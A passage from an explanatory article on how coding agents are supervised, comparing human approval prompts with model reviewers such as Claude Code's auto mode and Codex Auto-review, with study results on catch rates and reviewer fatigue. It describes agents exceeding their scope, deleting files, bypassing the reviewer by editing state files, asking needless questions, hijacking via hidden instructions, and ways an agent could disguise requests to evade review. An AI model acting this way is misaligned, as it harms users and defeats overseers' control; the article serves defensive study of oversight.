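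Finally, the calculation treats the catch rate as fixed. If each prompt makes people a little less attentive to the next, an unnecessary prompt also makes the necessary ones less useful.

### When asking more makes an agent less safe

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models this effect with 125 coding-agent actions. Software gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and refers the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability starts at 100%. After a certain number of reviews, it falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

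As the software refers more actions to the reviewer, fewer dangerous ones run without review, but the reviewer tires and misses more of the dangerous ones they check. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to refer | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if the reviewer sees everything |
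|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model rather than from observing people, and Turan says it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start. The model also doesn't let the reviewer recover, as a real one can by taking a break.

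The shares in the table are also not a guide for real products. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as needing approval or blocking, so even a reviewer who saw only 64% of the actions had many dangerous ones to find. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the risk scores were reasonably accurate, the safest share to review would probably be much smaller.

People may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had AI models play three reviewers and label the actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe, and agreement among all three was only moderate. These weren't human judgements, but real users surely differ too, so one threshold is unlikely to suit everybody.

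An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer tired after 25 reviews. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the software referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never if it referred 26%. Referring fewer actions only delayed the problem, because with about 250 harmless actions the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

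### Proceed, confirm, watch or refuse

Most products that ask only before some actions choose those actions by type. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that in effect sorts actions into four tiers.

| Tier | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Acts without asking | Browsing ordinary websites |
| Confirm | Stops for approval just before the action | Completing a purchase or sending an email |
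| Watch | Works only while the user stays active in the conversation | Using a website where the user is logged into a bank account |
| Refuse | Declines even if the user asks | Gambling or transferring money between accounts |

In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considers an underestimate because of limitations in the test. For critical actions, such as financial transactions and changes to who can open a document, the figure was at least 99.9%. The agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers. These results don't measure how well people answered, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the agent asked unnecessarily.

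The watch tier pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This ensures that the user is present, though they may not be paying attention. It also takes up more of the user's attention than any other tier, since they can't do much else while the agent works.

Google gives developers a similar system for agents that operate a computer. It labels a proposed action as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked, using categories such as payments, messages, new accounts and legal agreements. The developer's program then has to show the confirmation prompt or stop the action. Developers can also switch some categories off, though Google warns that the system may still ask for confirmation in some cases. In one example from Google's documentation, the developer switches off the category for changes to data so that an agent can clean up a folder by archiving old logs.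 That task is much like the disk-space request, in which a change to data did the damage.

Under Google's sample instructions, the agent does all the preparation first and asks for approval just before the last irreversible click. If the task is to send money, the agent fills in the recipient and amount, then stops before pressing "Send". The person makes one decision instead of several, with the details already on the screen.

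Asking just before the last click may be too late to protect private information, because a website can record what someone types before they submit it. OpenAI tells developers to count typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. OpenAI also says that text on a web page can't grant permission, so an agent still needs to ask when a page claims the user has already agreed.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions, with stricter rules for sending code or secrets to outsiders. Anthropic says the reviewer should never approve this, and a user who wants it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

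Developers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers. YoloFS refuses access. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue, ChatGPT agent sometimes carries on without the feedback it asked for. That is reasonable for a question about fonts, but it would defeat the purpose of asking about a payment.

### Agents that ask when they are unsure

A list of risky actions can't cover everything a user might care about. Agents also stop when they don't know how to proceed. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

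Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 of these stops. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and only 11% were to get approval before an action. So nearly half of the stops were about what the user wanted, which the user usually knows better than the agent. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

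These questions may matter more as tasks get harder, because people supervise hard tasks less closely. On Anthropic's service for developers, 87% of calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

An invented example shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose the agent in the disk-space example is 90% sure that the developer wants the five-month-old build deleted. The developer would lose an hour if the agent deleted it wrongly and five minutes if the agent kept it wrongly. On average, deleting the build would lose 0.1 × 60, or 6 minutes, and keeping it would lose 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 minutes. Without asking, the agent should therefore keep the build. A question that settles the matter would avoid that 4.5-minute expected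 loss, so it is worth up to 4.5 minutes of the developer's time. If the agent is 99.9% sure, deleting the build would lose only 3.6 seconds on average, so the question is hardly worth asking.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly proposes that an agent should ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next. To do this, the agent must estimate its uncertainty realistically, and agents often seem to ask too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) tested this by removing information from long tasks and giving the agents a simulated user to question. In the runs with questions, a model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary ones 38% of the time, while Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time. Across all the models, agents asked too little in 26% of these runs, and in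 48% of those that failed. Newer models may do better.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that other research has found agents inventing missing details instead of asking for them. The benchmark pairs cases in which the agent should stop with similar ones in which it should act, so an agent that always asks can't score well.

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. The researchers instead trained a small model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the query was ambiguous. The trained model beat the strongest competing method on three benchmarks, although these tested answering questions, not taking actions.

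The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines this condition for software tasks. The developer can say whether any customer still needs an old build, but may not know whether a build folder contains a link.

There is less evidence on when in a long task an agent should ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studies this question and notes that the broader benchmarks for long tasks don't vary the timing. The large savings from catching early errors suggest that an agent should ask early about any choice that much of the later work depends on. But some questions come up only during the work, as with the hotel charge that exceeded an unknown limit.

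An agent will ask only about what it is unsure of, however well it times its questions. It might well ask what "old" means before deleting any builds, but it has no reason to ask about the link to the test data if it doesn't know the link exists.

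## Should another AI model review the actions instead?

An agent won't ask about a mistake when it is sure it's right, and a person who has already answered 50 prompts may miss the mistake. A model reviewer is a second AI model that allows, blocks or escalates the agent's calls. It checks calls even when the agent has no doubts, and it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the model reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%.

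Those commands were clearly dangerous. Many calls are harder to judge because they are harmful only in a particular project or go beyond what a particular user wanted.

### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews a call

Auto mode is the best-documented model reviewer. Recent versions of Claude Code start new terminal sessions in this mode on every plan, including Enterprise, according to Anthropic's documentation. It sorts the agent's calls into three groups:

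1. **Calls that change nothing**, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. **Edits to project files** made with Claude Code's own editing tools also run without review, because the user can inspect them later.
3. **Most other calls** go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

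The review has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second uses step-by-step reasoning to reconsider any call the first flags. Anthropic found that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of employees' ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of real overreach. With both stages, the review blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls but missed 17% of real overreach. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

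The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't receive the results of the calls, because a file or web page could contain hidden instructions. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

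The reviewer then applies rules written in ordinary language. Anthropic divides the rules that block actions into "hard" and "soft" rules. Hard rules apply even if the user asks for the action, and the only built-in one bans sending private data to outsiders. Soft rules cover other risky actions, such as releasing software to customers, and the user can lift them by asking for that exact action. By default, the reviewer treats only the project folder and the online copies linked to it as trusted.

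When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

### How Codex's automatic review differs

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that considers only the agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox, which would otherwise go to the user.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
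|---|---|---|
| Calls reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Agent's messages to the user | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible to the reviewer |
| Results of earlier calls | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible to the reviewer |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after three in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after three in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

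A Codex user can override a refusal for one exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the rules don't allow an override.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how much a reviewer model can reduce interruptions. Of these actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

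In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved and refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. The first figure measures agreement with users, who sometimes approve harmful actions. The second may not hold for real overreach, which could be easier or harder to detect than the invented cases.

The two designs would treat the disk-space request differently. Codex's reviewer would never see `bash scripts/cleanup.sh` or `rm -r builds/ old`, because both run inside the sandbox. Claude Code's reviewer would see both calls, and could notice that the `rm` command deletes the whole `builds` folder when the user asked to delete only old files. But if the agent had only read `cleanup.sh`, the reviewer wouldn't see the script's contents and would have little reason to block it.

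### The request becomes the standard

A person can compare an agent's action with what they want, including things they never mentioned, but a model reviewer has to work from what they wrote. The user's request therefore becomes the standard for approving every later action.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a reviewer needs to see the user's request. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The agent should change the amount of one scheduled payment. If the notice contains hidden instructions, the agent might use the same tool to redirect a different payment to a stranger. A reviewer that has the request can tell these two calls apart, which a rule about the tool can't do.

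*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the request helps. It uses 100 runs in which agents tested computer systems for security weaknesses. Each task set limits, such as a server the agent mustn't touch, and was designed to tempt the agent to cross them. Five professional security testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls, and the majority judged 7.7% of them out of bounds.

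The researchers then had eight models judge the same calls. With only a set of general rules, seven of the models caught less than 5% of the violations. When the researchers added the user's request, the eight models caught between 60% and 94%.

Anthropic got nearly the opposite result when it tried a version of its reviewer that couldn't see the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous calls, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The results probably differ because the reviewers had different instructions. The *ScopeJudge* models had to find something the user had excluded, whereas Anthropic tells its reviewer to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised.

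### How close models come to professional judgement

The professionals in *ScopeJudge* agreed unanimously on 88.1% of the calls. To compare them with the models, Caldwell and colleagues used a score called F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of refusals that were correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 0.66. The professionals averaged 0.78 when the researchers compared each one with the majority of the others, and individual scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. The best model was therefore about as close to the consensus as the lowest-scoring professional.

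The table shows some of the trade-offs. The false refusal rates follow from the published results.

| Model and what it saw besides general rules | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, nothing else | 0% | 0.1% | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls | 87% | 7% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2, everything | 86% | 6% | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request | 94% | 13% | $4.20 |
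| Claude Opus 4.8, everything | 84% | 8% | $17.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request | 81% | 9% | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, request and earlier calls | 43% | 3% | $4.37 |

Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2 with the request and earlier calls where cost matters, and Opus 4.8 with the request alone where a missed violation would be very serious. Opus would refuse 188 of 1,000 calls, including about 115 legitimate ones. If a person reviewed every refusal and took eight seconds over each, as participants did in Yan's experiment, the reviews would take about 25 minutes, so the price of running the model may be a small part of the total cost.

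Reviewers sometimes did worse with more information. Sonnet 4.6 caught far fewer violations when it saw the earlier calls as well as the request. Auto mode originally used this model and gave it similar information, but with different instructions and two stages, so the 43% doesn't measure auto mode's performance. Anthropic also found that its reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it saw the agent's messages and the results of the agent's calls.

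Caldwell and colleagues ran each setup only once and didn't test whether an agent could deceive the reviewer. Violations were also much more common in their tests than in most ordinary work, where a larger share of the reviewer's refusals would be mistakes.

### When the request is ambiguous

In *ScopeJudge*, the user had stated the limits, but people often don't. In such cases, Anthropic's rule is that a general request doesn't authorise a drastic step. Claude may overwrite a project's shared history if the user asks for that specific operation, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo".

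The reviewer has trouble applying this rule. Anthropic examined the real cases of overreach that its reviewer had missed. In most of them, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user's earlier approval of something similar could be enough to cause this mistake.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The tasks involved cleaning up branches (separate lines of work in a project), cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing generated files. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open exactly what the agent could touch or how much risk it could take.

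The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the unauthorised ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the counts for all the actions, and the counts for the reviewed ones can be calculated from the published rates.

| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
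|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 | 19.0% | 19.8% |
| Actions the reviewer saw | 27 of 91 | 22 of 69 | 29.7% | 31.9% |

The catch rate and the false refusal rate are almost equal in both rows, so auto mode did no better on these requests than blocking actions at random.

More than a third of the actions never reached the reviewer because the agent edited project files directly. This mattered most when the task was to remove generated files, much like the disk-space request. The agent often couldn't use the expected command, so it edited the files that recorded the system's state. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in that task.

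Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They also tested an early version, and a Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. When a request is ambiguous, people could reasonably disagree with some of those labels. Still, many everyday requests are vague, and this test suggests that a reviewer can't reliably infer what the user left out.

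It could ask the user instead, but people approved 46.1% of the overreach that a model escalated to them in Yan's experiment.

### When the harm is hidden in a script

A clear request doesn't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* tested this with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

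With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran in the researchers' own harness with no approval. Auto mode also wrongly blocked the command in 3.9% of the matching harmless tasks. Human reviewers faced the same problem with the identical `cleanup.sh` prompts.

The researchers' alternative, Caper, combines a model reviewer with staging. It runs each command in an isolated copy, records what the command changed or tried to send, and gives that record to the reviewer. It then keeps or discards the changes. When Caper replaced the usual reviewer inside Claude Code, only 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it wrongly blocked 2.0% of the twins. On another set of 682 tasks, where the harm was often easier to see, it reduced the rate of harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

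The record had to come from a real run. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, a reviewer given those predictions prevented most of the harm but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's reviewer instead of the usual Claude model, so these figures don't describe the product as sold. A different model might have flagged more harmful actions, but also more of their harmless twins.

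Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it blocks network access during the trial run. Commands that need a real reply from a website therefore can't complete normally.

### Fewer harmful sessions in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

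Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flagged all of the harmful ones. If it flagged 381 sessions in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode or how it chose which sessions to flag. The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions for minor reasons if those sessions are longer and contain more actions.

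Users also weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. Some people leave auto mode when they work on systems that customers depend on, where serious damage is most likely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who does this. If many others do the same, manual approval will look worse because people use it for riskier work. Auto mode could also look worse if people give it larger and less closely defined tasks.

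The grades also came from a model. If that model misses the same kinds of harm as the reviewer, it will undercount the harm that auto mode let through. Anthropic doesn't say which model it used or how well the grades matched human judgement.

The comparison is still useful because the sessions involved real work, unlike the experiment with paid testers. But Anthropic could have found the same gap even if auto mode made no difference.

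### What outside testing found

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for harmful actions that auto mode would miss. Apollo inserted invented failures into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the examples that auto mode missed, along with advice. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether an online project is public.

Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of cases that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the cases the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the cases to be difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't report how often the new version blocked legitimate actions in this test.

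Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a reviewer should step in when an agent first writes a risky change or wait until the agent is about to run or publish it. The paper's numbers don't settle this. Stepping in early may block work that would never have caused harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

In another outside test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions. None of its 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

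### Shared errors between agent and reviewer

A reviewer adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent misreads 10 requests and the reviewer misses 17% of such errors, fewer than two get through. If the reviewer misreads the same requests in the same way, all 10 get through. Auto mode normally uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its reviewer, but it may use the same model as the agent if Sonnet 5 isn't available.

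A reviewer can disagree with the agent even when both are copies of the same model, because the reviewer has a different job and doesn't read the agent's arguments. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat the need for approval as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

*Shall We Approve?* gives some support for separating the reviewer from the agent. In YoloFS, the staging system described earlier, the agent itself saw the changes after each command, and 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. In Caper, which has a separate reviewer, the figure was 6.9%. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the separate reviewer may not explain the whole gap.

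Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors of judgement, but it doesn't give the reviewer missing information. In the auto mode test with hidden scripts, the agent and reviewer came from different companies, and the reviewer still failed to stop most of the harm.

An agent could also deliberately hide what it is doing, which would be more serious. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't designed to stop this, since such an agent could make its request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

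### Who sets the rules, and who can inspect them?

Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often make people choose between constant prompts and a model reviewer they can hardly inspect or control. In Codex, for example, users could switch the reviewer on or off for a session but couldn't choose which tools it covered.

The companies do publish a good deal about their coding agents. Claude Code can print its reviewer's rules and list recently blocked actions, and OpenAI's default policy is open source. Users can edit both sets of rules. But they can't tell from reading a rule how a model will apply it. Sharma and colleagues tested five permission systems, including auto mode, and found that results could change when they used a different model or asked the same questions again. A list of blocked actions also leaves out any harmful ones that the reviewer allowed.

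The company that sells the agent also decides what counts as acceptable by default. It has an interest in making the agent safe, but also in having it finish work without annoying users. These defaults can change. Anthropic first said auto mode would block sending changes straight to a project's main branch, but auto mode now allows this by default.

A user who disagrees can add a rule that forces a prompt, but the suggested rule matches only commands that begin with `git push`, which is the usual weakness of filters on command text. Editing the reviewer's own rules is also risky, because a user who writes a new list of hard rules that omits the defaults removes the built-in rule against sending private data to outsiders.

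### What users stop seeing

Approval prompts give people a rough idea of what an agent is doing, even if they rarely refuse a request. In auto mode, people can lose track of what the agent is doing. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, told Vorwerck that he runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He left one agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and found three sets of proposed changes in the morning.

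He can still inspect those changes, and he might not have learned much more from answering a prompt every few minutes. The interviews with developers described earlier suggest that people who approve calls often don't understand what the agent is doing either. None of the tests of auto mode measured how well users understood the work afterwards.

Auto mode still raises two concerns. It encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so users may lose chances to say what they want as well as to catch errors. And after repeated blocks, Claude Code hands the next decisions to a user who may not have followed the session for hours.

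Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise skip all the prompts, but may be worse for someone who reads each one carefully. It also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some of its customers already divide their work this way. The Gusto engineer checks each tool call by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to speak to other people on his behalf.
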